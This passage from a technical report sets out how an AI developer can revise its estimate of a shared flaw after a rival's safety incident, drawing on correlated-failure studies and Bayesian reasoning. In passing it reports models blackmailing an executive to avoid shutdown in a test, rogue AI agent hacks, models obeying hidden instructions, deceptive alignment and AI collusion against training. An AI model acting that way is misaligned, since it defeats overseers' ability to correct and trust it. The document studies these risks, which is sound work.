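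Legal duties to report incidents could make this evidence less selective. In California, SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets out, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

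- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

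Many failures that would usefully warn other developers fall below these thresholds. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below them (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could bypass another company's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

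B would learn little even from an incident that did qualify. The reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not ask for the cause. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

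The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Employees and contractors can also report problems to the office anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

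Lawyers and other commentators disagree about how far the duty to report extends. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the duty covered even the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports Commission officials as saying that both companies had informed them before making public disclosures. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what providers submit, so a developer in B's position still depends largely on what the companies choose to publish.

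## Measuring how often related systems fail together

B's estimate of the carry-over probability, s, relied on judgements, such as the 0.8 chance that its model would obey the same hidden instructions as A's. Researchers have measured how often related systems fail on the same tasks, which is different from s but can inform those judgements.

The oldest work concerns safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using two-version schemes in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. The technique's appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, two independent versions fail together once in a million.

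### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independence is unlikely even if the teams never speak to each other. They gave each possible input x a number θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. If we choose two programs independently, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over the inputs that occur in real use gives

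probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. E[θ] is the failure probability, p, of a program chosen at random, so E[θ]² is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative. On average, then, two programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and they match independence only if every input is equally difficult.

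Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. Each program fails on 0.1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, both would fail once in a million uses. But the probability of joint failure, E[θ²], is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. If one program has failed, the input must have been difficult, so the other program fails with probability 0.1, a hundred times its usual rate.

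Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficult real inputs are, so they tried several invented patterns. In one, every programmer's version handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and no input causes more than one version in ten to fail. A single program then fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A voting system would need five versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion if the versions failed independently, but under the model it needs seventeen.

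The same reasoning applies to mistakes as well as inputs, and this form of it matters more for assessing B. Some mistakes are easy to make and others take unusually bad luck. A mistake that A has made is more likely to be one of the easy ones, so B is more likely to have made it than a mistake picked at random from all possible mistakes, even if A and B share no parts.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. An input can then have a difficulty of θ₁(x) under one method and θ₂(x) under the other, and

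probability that both fail = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult under both methods. Unlike the variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are difficult under one method tend to be easy under the other. Programs written by different methods can then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In the example, suppose each method has its own difficult 1% of inputs. If the two sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If a tenth of each set is common to both, a failure of one program raises the other's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.01. If the sets are identical, it rises to 0.1, as before, and the second method brings no benefit. So B needs to know whether its training method and A's go wrong in the same situations, not just that the methods differ.

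*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make programs more reliable but less diverse. Suppose both teams use the same tests and fix every fault affecting half of the difficult inputs. Each program's failure rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. The remaining difficult inputs are as hard as before, so if one program fails, the other still fails with probability 0.1. That is now 200 times its usual rate, up from 100. Two AI developers who buy tests from the same supplier could be in this position, with fewer failures overall but a larger proportional increase in the probability that one system fails when the other does.

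### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed its own set of 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

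The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and only four had failure rates above 1 in 1,000. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases if failures were independent. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level requires, since the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

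Their counts also let us estimate the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If one of two randomly chosen programs fails on a case, the other also fails on it with a probability of about 0.018. The average failure rate was 0.0007, so one failure makes the other about 26 times as likely.

Pairs varied widely around that average. One program from the University of California failed on 97 cases, and one from the University of Virginia also failed on 94 of them. Another California program failed on 260 cases, and none of the nine Virginia programs failed on any of those. We could not have predicted from where the students worked which pairs would fail together. For a developer in B's position, an average over many pairs is therefore a poor substitute for a measurement of its own pair.

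Knight and Leveson also examined the code and found that programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Another mistake, involving three points on a straight line, made one program fail 231 times and a second 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The carry-over probability is about whether the flaw is present, so counts of simultaneous failures can make it look too low.

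The experiment started a long dispute. Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop it, argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson had anticipated some objections in their paper. Most of their programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. But the programmer with the most real-time experience made several of the same faults as others. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and didn't claim that N-version programming never works. The objections give reason to think that the size of the effect may well differ in professional software, but much less reason to assume that separate teams fail independently.

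### Shared mistakes in AI models

The largest comparison of language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). For every pair of models on two public leaderboards, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, average agreement was 42%, against 13% by chance.

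Kim and colleagues then used regression, a method for separating the effects of several factors, to find what made pairs agree. The table shows how much each factor added to the agreement rate.

| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not available |
| Both models more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +0.050 | +0.135 |

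On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer. Under the difficulty model, one reason may be that models stop making the easy mistakes as they improve, which leaves the mistakes that most models make. Another possible reason is that the answer key is wrong for some questions, so the best models are all marked wrong for giving the right answer. Either way, B can't assume that a strong model from another company is unrelated to its own.

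Public information about a model's origins can also be misleading. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The factors in their regressions explained 34% to 61% of the variation in agreement, so a checklist of shared elements leaves much of it unexplained.

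Comparisons of existing models can't easily separate the effect of one shared element from the effects of everything else the models have in common. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) avoided some of this problem by training several kinds of model on the same data and measuring the correlation between their errors. On house prices, three different kinds of model had correlations above 0.7. On small photographs, models of similar design had strongly correlated errors, but most pairs of different designs had only weak correlations. Correlations were more widespread among large language models fine-tuned on the same financial text than among the image models. In these experiments, the effect of shared data depended on the task and on how similar the models were in other ways. Li and colleagues deliberately used small training sets and did not try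 to make the models accurate, so the sizes of the correlations may not apply to commercial systems.

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models 500 everyday calculation problems, marked each answer right or wrong, and correlated the results between pairs of models. The correlations ran from about 0.38 to 0.65, and the highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different developers. Most of the researchers work for an online calculator company, whose own calculators supplied the correct answers. Answers had to match to the last displayed digit, and about 35% of the errors involved rounding or precision. Like a faulty test oracle, a strict or mistaken answer key makes models fail together, so it can inflate these correlations.

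### What a correlation means when failures are rare

DeepSeek failed on 48% of the ORCA problems. The correlation of 0.65 between its failures and Claude's implies that it failed on about 78% of the problems Claude got wrong, only about 1.6 times its usual rate. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one failure made another 26 times more likely, yet the correlation between two of their programs, calculated in the same way, was only about 0.018.

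The figures look contradictory because correlation depends on how common failures are. If two systems each have failure probability p and their failures have correlation r, then

probability that one fails, given that the other has = p + r(1 − p).

With p at 0.5 and r at 0.4, the result is 0.7, a modest increase. With p at 0.001 and the same r, it is about 0.4, or 400 times p. Knight and Leveson's correlation of 0.018 was enough for a 26-fold increase because their programs rarely failed. A correlation from a test that models fail half the time therefore can't be applied to a failure of B that happens once in 100,000 uses. Nobody has shown that r stays the same as failures become rarer, and the two kinds of failure will usually have quite different triggers.

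Some correlations are also high for reasons that have little to do with the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compared these with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concluded that the three models were in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

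This measure can show a high correlation even when two forecasters' guesses are unrelated, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two people who know nothing about the answers make unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of guesses adds 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between Spiro's models. The comparison with human forecasters therefore means little unless the human figures come from the same calculation. Spiro's evidence of a shared bias is more convincing. All three models gave too high a probability of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and unrelated errors would not be in the same direction so consistently.

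### Predicting which models will fail together

Ideally, B could tell how closely its model is related to A's without seeing A's weights or training data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether ordinary text from two models is enough to do this. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured the similarity of the answers with a file compressor. A compressor saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two texts take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns. To remove similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often, they repeated the measurement with the characters scrambled and subtracted the similarity this explained.

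They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. For each of the 703 pairs, they calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one got wrong. They also used the other 36 models' choices to correct for tempting wrong answers. This measure suits B's purposes better than the rate of agreement when both models are wrong, because it also reflects how often they are wrong together.

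Models whose text had less in common shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation between difference in text and shared failure was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared failure, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among pairs with the most similar text to 0.086 among pairs with the least similar text. A standard measure of how similar the answers were in meaning showed almost no such trend.

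A correlation of −0.22 is too weak to predict much about any single pair, and even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would produce. The result also depends heavily on the correction for scrambled text. Without it, pairs with less similar text shared slightly more failures. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable. But the method requires only the models' output, so B could include A's model and its own in the comparison if A's is open to the public.

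### Evidence about unsafe behaviour

Evidence about shared safety failures is thinner than evidence about wrong quiz answers, which are plentiful and easy to count. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. So the same unsafe behaviour can appear in models from competing companies, even though their weights differ. But the situation was extreme, and the researchers had built it to leave the model few other options, so we can't infer from these high rates how often the models would share a rarer failure in ordinary use.

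A second experiment from 2025 found that one model can pass traits, including harmful tendencies, to another through training data that doesn't refer to them. Researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student picked up the trait when it had the same base model as the teacher, but generally not when the base models differed. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

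This matters to B because its model started from the same base weights as A's. If B trained its model on text from A's model, a fault could have passed to B's model through data that looked clean, and a search of that data would not find it. The same data would be less worrying if B had used a different base model. Shared weights and shared data together can therefore carry more risk than either seems to alone, so B should ask about both together.

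Dung and Mai give an example of how much a weakness shared between training methods could matter. If ten safety methods each fail with probability 0.1 and are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, the figure is 0.1, and nine of the methods add nothing. Of the seven methods they examined, three are easy to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By their analysis, all three could fail in these five conditions:

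- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training and applies them in new situations.

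The last two of the three methods share a sixth weakness, that AI systems could collude to undermine the training. So if A used human ratings and B used an AI's, the different labels give B little reason to lower s. Debate between models and direct changes to a model's internal representations are much less alike. Dung and Mai mark only the last condition in the list as a clear weakness of both.

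Dung and Mai are inconsistent about iterated amplification. In their table, they mark it as not prone to deception or collusion, but in their text they write that it may be prone to both. Also, systems that share a weakness don't necessarily share a flaw. Two developers may both depend on answers being easy to check, but this causes no trouble on tasks where answers are easy to check.

### Using the measurements to set a range for s

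None of these figures can serve as B's carry-over probability. Agreement between wrong answers is measured only when both models are wrong, so it leaves out the chance that B's model errs. If B's model errs on 40% of the questions that A's model gets wrong, and the two then agree 60% of the time, they make the same mistake on only 24% of A's errors. That 24% would still describe frequent mistakes on quizzes, while A's failure was a rare event that needed a particular trigger and a faulty filter.

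The measurements are more useful for ranking pairs of models. B could give its own model, A's model and several others the same questions and see which pairs most often make the same mistakes. If B's model shares mistakes with A's about as often as two versions from one company do, B has a reason to keep the behaviour link high. If it shares them no more often with A's than with the other models, B's further training may have changed more than B thought, though it could still have left this habit in place.

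Failures of the same kind make a better comparison than quiz questions. Suppose B finds 20 published examples of hidden instructions that A's model obeys, and B's own model obeys 15 of them. That supports a value of around 0.75 for the behaviour link. This estimate is only a guide, because people may publish attacks that work on many models and leave out those that work on one.

B can then check how much the remaining uncertainty matters. Suppose the evidence leaves the behaviour link anywhere between 0.4 and 0.95, instead of exactly 0.8. Multiplying by the 0.75 for the filter gives a probability between 0.30 and 0.71 that B has the problem if the base model was the cause. That cause had a weight of 0.4, and the other possible causes contributed 0.06, so s lies between

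0.4 × 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.71 + 0.06 ≈ 0.35.

A wide range for the behaviour link gives a fairly narrow range for s, because B doesn't know whether the base model caused the failure. Better measurements of how closely the models are related can't settle that question.

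## Combining the evidence when a particular shared flaw is suspected

B's prior flaw probability, π, was 0.01, and its 3,000 clean runs multiply the odds of the flaw by 0.24. A's failure changes the starting probability.

The cause of A's failure is also present in B's system with probability s. If it isn't, B's system may still have a flaw of the same kind for reasons unrelated to A, and for that case B can keep its old estimate, π. After the report, and leaving the tests aside, the probability of the flaw is therefore

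q = s + (1 − s)π.

For B, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.307. It hardly matters whether B's estimate of s already allowed for its engineers making A's mistake on their own, because dropping the second term would change the final answer only from 9.6% to 9.3%.

The clean tests then multiply the odds by their likelihood ratio, L, which is the probability that all n runs would miss the flaw:

L = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n

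odds of the flaw after both pieces of evidence = L × q ÷ (1 − q).

| Evidence that B takes into account | Odds of the flaw | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0101 | 1% |
| 3,000 clean runs | 0.0024 | 0.24% |
| A's report | 0.443 | 30.7% |
| Both | 0.106 | 9.6% |

The report multiplies the odds that B's system has the flaw by about 44, and the tests divide them by about 4. The system is still very probably free of the flaw, but the flaw is now forty times as probable as B thought the day before. If the flaw would cause a failure once in 1,000 real uses, its contribution to B's estimate of the failure probability, p, rises from about 2 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

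### Assumptions behind the formula

L is normally one probability divided by another, but here the denominator is 1 because the formula assumes that a system without the flaw always tests clean for it. That assumption is reasonable if B's staff check every apparent failure and discard the false alarms. It can cause a large error if even a sound system would be expected to set off some alarms.

Suppose B's monitor normally raises a false alarm about once in 1,000 runs, but has raised none in 3,000. The most likely explanation may be that the monitor is not working. If blind tests produce no alarms, true or false, the probability of seeing no alarms in the 3,000 runs is 0.202 for a system with the flaw and 0.240 for a sound one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84 instead of 0.24, and the probability of the flaw is 27%.

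Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a more extreme case. In their model of testing, as in B's, software always passes if the test oracle is faulty. In one example, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident that p is below 0.001, but after 17,921 runs without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%. The assessor had expected even good software to fail about once in 2,500 runs, or about seven times in 17,921, so the lack of failures raises the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright searched for such cases by computer, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce them.

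The same thing can happen with witnesses. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) assume that half of all suspects in police line-ups are guilty and that 1% of line-ups are so biased that nine witnesses in ten pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Using error rates from experiments, they found that confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. In B's formula, by contrast, more clean runs can never make the flaw more probable, because a sound system passes every time.

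In the formula, b must also be the probability that the tests are blind *if the flaw is present*. This may be higher than the probability that they are blind in general, because whoever overlooked a danger when building the system may have overlooked it again when designing the tests. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, software has passed 4,602 tests and a formal check against its specification, but an assessor has a 20% doubt about that specification. The remaining doubt that p is below 0.001 is about 0.0002 if the oracle would be right even when the specification was wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle would be wrong whenever the specification was.

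The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so B should count repeats of the same scenario as fewer runs.

Finally, B has used the same d and b for every possible cause of A's failure. Causes that B had not thought of account for 0.04 of the 0.307, and its tests are less likely to catch them. If b is 0.8 for these unknown causes and 0.2 for the rest, the final probability is 12% instead of 9.6%. The unknown causes' share of the probability also rises from 13% before testing to 34% afterwards, because the tests do more to rule out the other causes.

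### When clean tests cancel the report

Clean tests cancel the report if they bring the odds back to where they stood before B had either piece of evidence. This requires

L ≤ [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)],

which simplifies to L ≤ (1 − s)π ÷ q. For B, the right-hand side is 0.007 ÷ 0.307, or 0.0228. Its actual L is 0.24, about ten times too high.

If B were certain that its tests could show the flaw, b would be 0 and L would be 0.999^n, which falls to 0.0228 after about 3,780 runs. With b at 0.01, B would need about 4,350 runs, and with b at 0.02, about 5,850. If b is above 0.0228, repeating the same tests can never be enough, because L cannot fall below b.

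| Clean runs | b = 0.2 | b = 0.02 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| 100,000 | 8.1% | 0.9% | practically zero |

More runs help so little in the second column because they address only a small part of B's remaining risk. If B's system has the flaw despite 3,000 clean runs, there is an 83% chance that the tests were blind to it (0.2 ÷ 0.24). Another 7,000 runs would expose the flaw in most of the other 17% of cases, where the tests can detect it but have missed it by chance.

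Cancelling the report in this sense returns the estimate for B to 1%, but the estimate was lower than that the day before the news because B already had its clean runs. Returning to that lower estimate with b at 0 would take about 3,780 runs on top of the 3,000.

The crossover also depends on π. With π at 0.001, L would have to fall to 0.0023, so even a 0.3% chance that the tests can't detect the flaw would be too high. A developer who was very sure that the system didn't have the flaw will find it harder to recover that confidence through testing, because the report reduced it more.

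Computer security provides an example of the same limit. Many encryption systems need large prime numbers, and a common test for them lets a non-prime through at most a quarter of the time. Sixty-four independent rounds would reduce the chance of error to one in 2^128. But Gunn and colleagues estimated that a stray memory error has about a 2.6 in 10 trillion chance, over a month, of making the program accept every number. The probability of error is then

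4^(−k) × (1 − f) + f,

where k is the number of rounds and f is the chance of the memory error. This is B's formula for L, with f in place of b and 0.75 in place of d. After about 21 rounds, the memory error is the larger risk, and further rounds barely help.

For the same reason, B should be suspicious of any calculation that sets b to exactly 0. With 10,000 clean runs, b = 0 gives a flaw probability of 1 in 50,000, while b = 0.01 gives about 1 in 225. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general point using the example of a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

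A long, consistent record of clean results is no sign that the tests work, because tests that are blind to the flaw come out clean every time. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that under some conditions a second positive result from the same instrument supports a hypothesis more than one from a different instrument would, because agreement suggests that the instrument is reliable. But in their model an unreliable instrument gives random answers. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) instead modelled unreliable sources as systematically biased and largely restored the usual preference for varied evidence, though it agreed with Bovens and Hartmann that more independence doesn't always give stronger support.

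B's clean record is slight evidence that its tests are blind. A's report gives B reason to think the flaw may be there, and working tests would probably have found it. If blindness is equally likely with or without the flaw, the clean runs raise its probability from 0.20 to 0.26. Using 0.26 as a new value of b in the formula would count the clean runs twice, because L already takes them into account.

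### Reports that undermine the tests

So far, A's report has affected only the probability of the flaw. It may also give B a reason to trust its own tests less. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished these two effects. Rebutting evidence is a reason to believe a conclusion is false, while undercutting evidence is a reason to doubt that the grounds for the conclusion support it in this case (*Defeasible Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If a wall looks red, a trustworthy friend who says it is white rebuts the conclusion that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall undercuts that conclusion, though the wall may still be red.

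Suppose A adds that its system had passed 3,000 runs of the same supplier's tests before it failed. A's system was certain to pass if those tests are blind to the flaw, but had only a 5% chance of passing if they can show it and d was the same for A. A's clean record multiplies the odds that the tests are blind by about 20, from 0.25 to 5, which raises b from 0.2 to about 0.83. B lowers this to 0.8 because A may have set up the tests a little differently.

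With b at 0.8, L is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, so B's clean record now provides very little evidence. The table shows the report's two effects separately.

| | Tests as B first judged them (b = 0.2) | Tests that B now distrusts (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw probability of 0.01 before testing | 0.24% | 0.81% |
| Flaw probability of 0.307 before testing | 9.6% | 26.4% |

By itself, the undercutting evidence raises B's probability only from 0.24% to 0.81%. It could never raise it above 1%, the probability B assigned without any tests, because undercutting evidence removes reassurance without adding a reason to think the flaw is there. It raises the probability much more when combined with rebutting evidence, because B is then relying on the tests to bring down a much higher probability.

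How much undercutting evidence matters depends on what the confidence rested on. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) discusses the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's objection that undercutting evidence has an effect only in combination with beliefs about what one's conclusion is based on. This applies to B. If B had ruled out the flaw by reading the relevant code, learning that its tests could not detect it would not change confidence that the flaw is absent.

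### The order of the evidence

B multiplied its odds by 0.24 for the tests and then by 44 for the report. If it had read the report first and tested afterwards, it would have multiplied by the same numbers in the opposite order and still reached 9.6%. A developer makes a mistake if it feels more or less alarmed because of the order in which the good and bad news arrived.

Undercutting evidence makes this harder to get right. If B had recorded only its conclusion, "0.24%", it could not redo the calculation with b at 0.8. It needs to keep the number of runs and its estimates of π, d and b so that it can revise whichever of them the next report affects.

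In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Weisberg argues that this is a deep problem for Bayesian reasoning. For example, you might see what looks like a red jellybean and then notice that the lights are tinted red. Your final opinion of its colour should not depend on which you noticed first. But if your first glance made you certain that the jellybean was red, Bayes' rule can never reduce that certainty, so noticing the lights has no effect. In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities, and that with a suitable set it can handle later reasons for doubt. Gallow thinks the problem is real and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on one's background theory.

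B can avoid the trouble without settling the dispute. It should record its evidence as "our staff noticed no failures in 3,000 runs", not as "our system passed". It should also start b above zero, because odds of 0 stay at 0 no matter what later reports multiply them by.

### Counting one failure twice

The order of the evidence doesn't matter, but B must use each piece only once. By definition, π excludes A's failure, which is accounted for through s. Suppose one team at B reads the report and raises the flaw probability from 0.01 to 0.307. If a second team then uses 0.307 as π and applies s again, q becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.307, or 0.515, and the final probability is 20%, twice what it should be.

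A less obvious version of the mistake has a smaller effect. An engineer may read about A's failure, feel that such flaws are more common than everyone thought, and raise π to 0.1 before starting the calculation. The result would be 12%. Using a value of π recorded before the report appeared prevents both mistakes. If there is no such value, someone who hasn't read the report could estimate π from B's development records.

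### Which estimate to improve

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. With no inputs changed, the answer is 9.6%.

| Input | Favourable value | Result | Unfavourable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.6 | 26.8% |
| b | 0.02 | 3.0% | 0.8 | 26.4% |
| d | 0.01 | 8.1% | 0.0001 | 26.0% |
| π | 0.001 | 9.3% | 0.05 | 10.8% |

A fiftyfold change in π barely affects the answer. Colleagues who disagreed strongly about the system before the report should therefore nearly agree afterwards, provided they accept the same s. The value of π mattered a great deal before the report, but it is no longer worth debating.

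B would use one of the two values of s if A named the cause, so A's answer could move the result to 1.5% or to 27%. If A won't name it, B has much less to gain from studying s, because B's earlier range of 0.18 to 0.35 gives results between 5% and 12%.

After asking A about the cause, B should investigate b, whose plausible range of 0.05 to 0.5 gives results between 4% and 19%. B can do this without A's help, whereas investigating s requires it.

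A better estimate of d matters mainly if its true value may be below 0.001. A higher value would make almost no difference, because 3,000 runs already catch most of what the tests can catch.

If B is unsure about d, it should calculate L for each possible value of d and average the results. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.0001. L is 0.24 for the first value and 0.79 for the second, so the average is 0.52 and the flaw probability is 18.6%. Averaging the two values of d first would give 13.5%, which is too low because it doesn't fully account for how much more likely a flaw is to go undetected in 3,000 runs when it rarely appears.

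### Working with guesses

All four inputs are guesses, so a sceptic could fairly object that 9.6% is too precise. But B still has to decide whether to keep its system running, and leaving it running is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about AI risk by a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people must work with them whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. Bishop and colleagues also regard expert judgement as inevitable in claims about software.

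B can replace each guess with a range and see which conclusions hold across those ranges. Salako and Muhammad describe two ways to use the results. Someone interested in robustness checks whether the gap between the highest and lowest answers is small enough that not knowing the exact inputs does no harm. Someone who wants to be conservative checks only whether the worst answer is acceptable.

Suppose B estimates that s lies between 0.18 and 0.35, d between 0.0003 and 0.003, and b between 0.05 and 0.5. It keeps π at 0.01, since changing π makes little difference to the result. The most favourable combination gives a flaw probability of 1.1%, and the least favourable gives 28%. B shouldn't dismiss the least favourable combination as unlikely, because s and b would probably both be high if one supplier provided both the faulty part and the tests.

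The gap is wide, but some conclusions hold throughout it:

- The report outweighs the 3,000 clean runs, because the flaw is always more probable than the 1% that B started from.
- More of the same tests cannot reverse this. Even with s at 0.18, L would have to fall below 0.044, and b alone is at least 0.05.
- B's system probably doesn't have the flaw, because the probability always stays well below one half.

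Given these ranges, the probability could be above or below 10%. If B's policy is to withdraw a system above 10%, B cannot apply the policy until it narrows the range for b or learns the cause of A's failure. If the limit is 1%, the whole range of probabilities is above it, so B can apply the policy and withdraw the system without better estimates.

The conclusion about whether clean tests can cancel the report is less secure than some of the others, because it depends on the starting point, π. If B allows π to be as high as 0.05, the tests cancel the report when L is below 0.19, and L could be as low as 0.05 at the favourable end of the ranges. The choice of π still has little effect on the final probability.

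If the ranges are wide enough, none of the conclusions holds. Suppose B can say only that s is between 0.01 and 0.9, and that b could be anything from 0 to 1. The flaw probability could then be anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 90%. The report still makes the flaw more probable, but B cannot say whether the report or the clean record matters more. Choosing a number from the middle of that range would hide B's uncertainty.

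## Combining the evidence when the systems are only broadly similar

Sometimes Developer A's failure gives Developer B nothing specific to check in its own system, because A doesn't know the cause or the cause lies in a part that B doesn't use. B can still learn a little from the failure, because A and B hired similar engineers, used similar methods and worked under similar pressure. If that way of working produced one unsafe system, it may produce them more often than B had thought.

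This reasoning is an alternative to the carry-over probability, s. If B put the same failure through both, it would count it twice.

### The product-family model

Littlewood and Wright's 1995 model was built for evidence of this kind. It has three levels:

1. Each run of a product fails independently, with that product's own failure probability, p.
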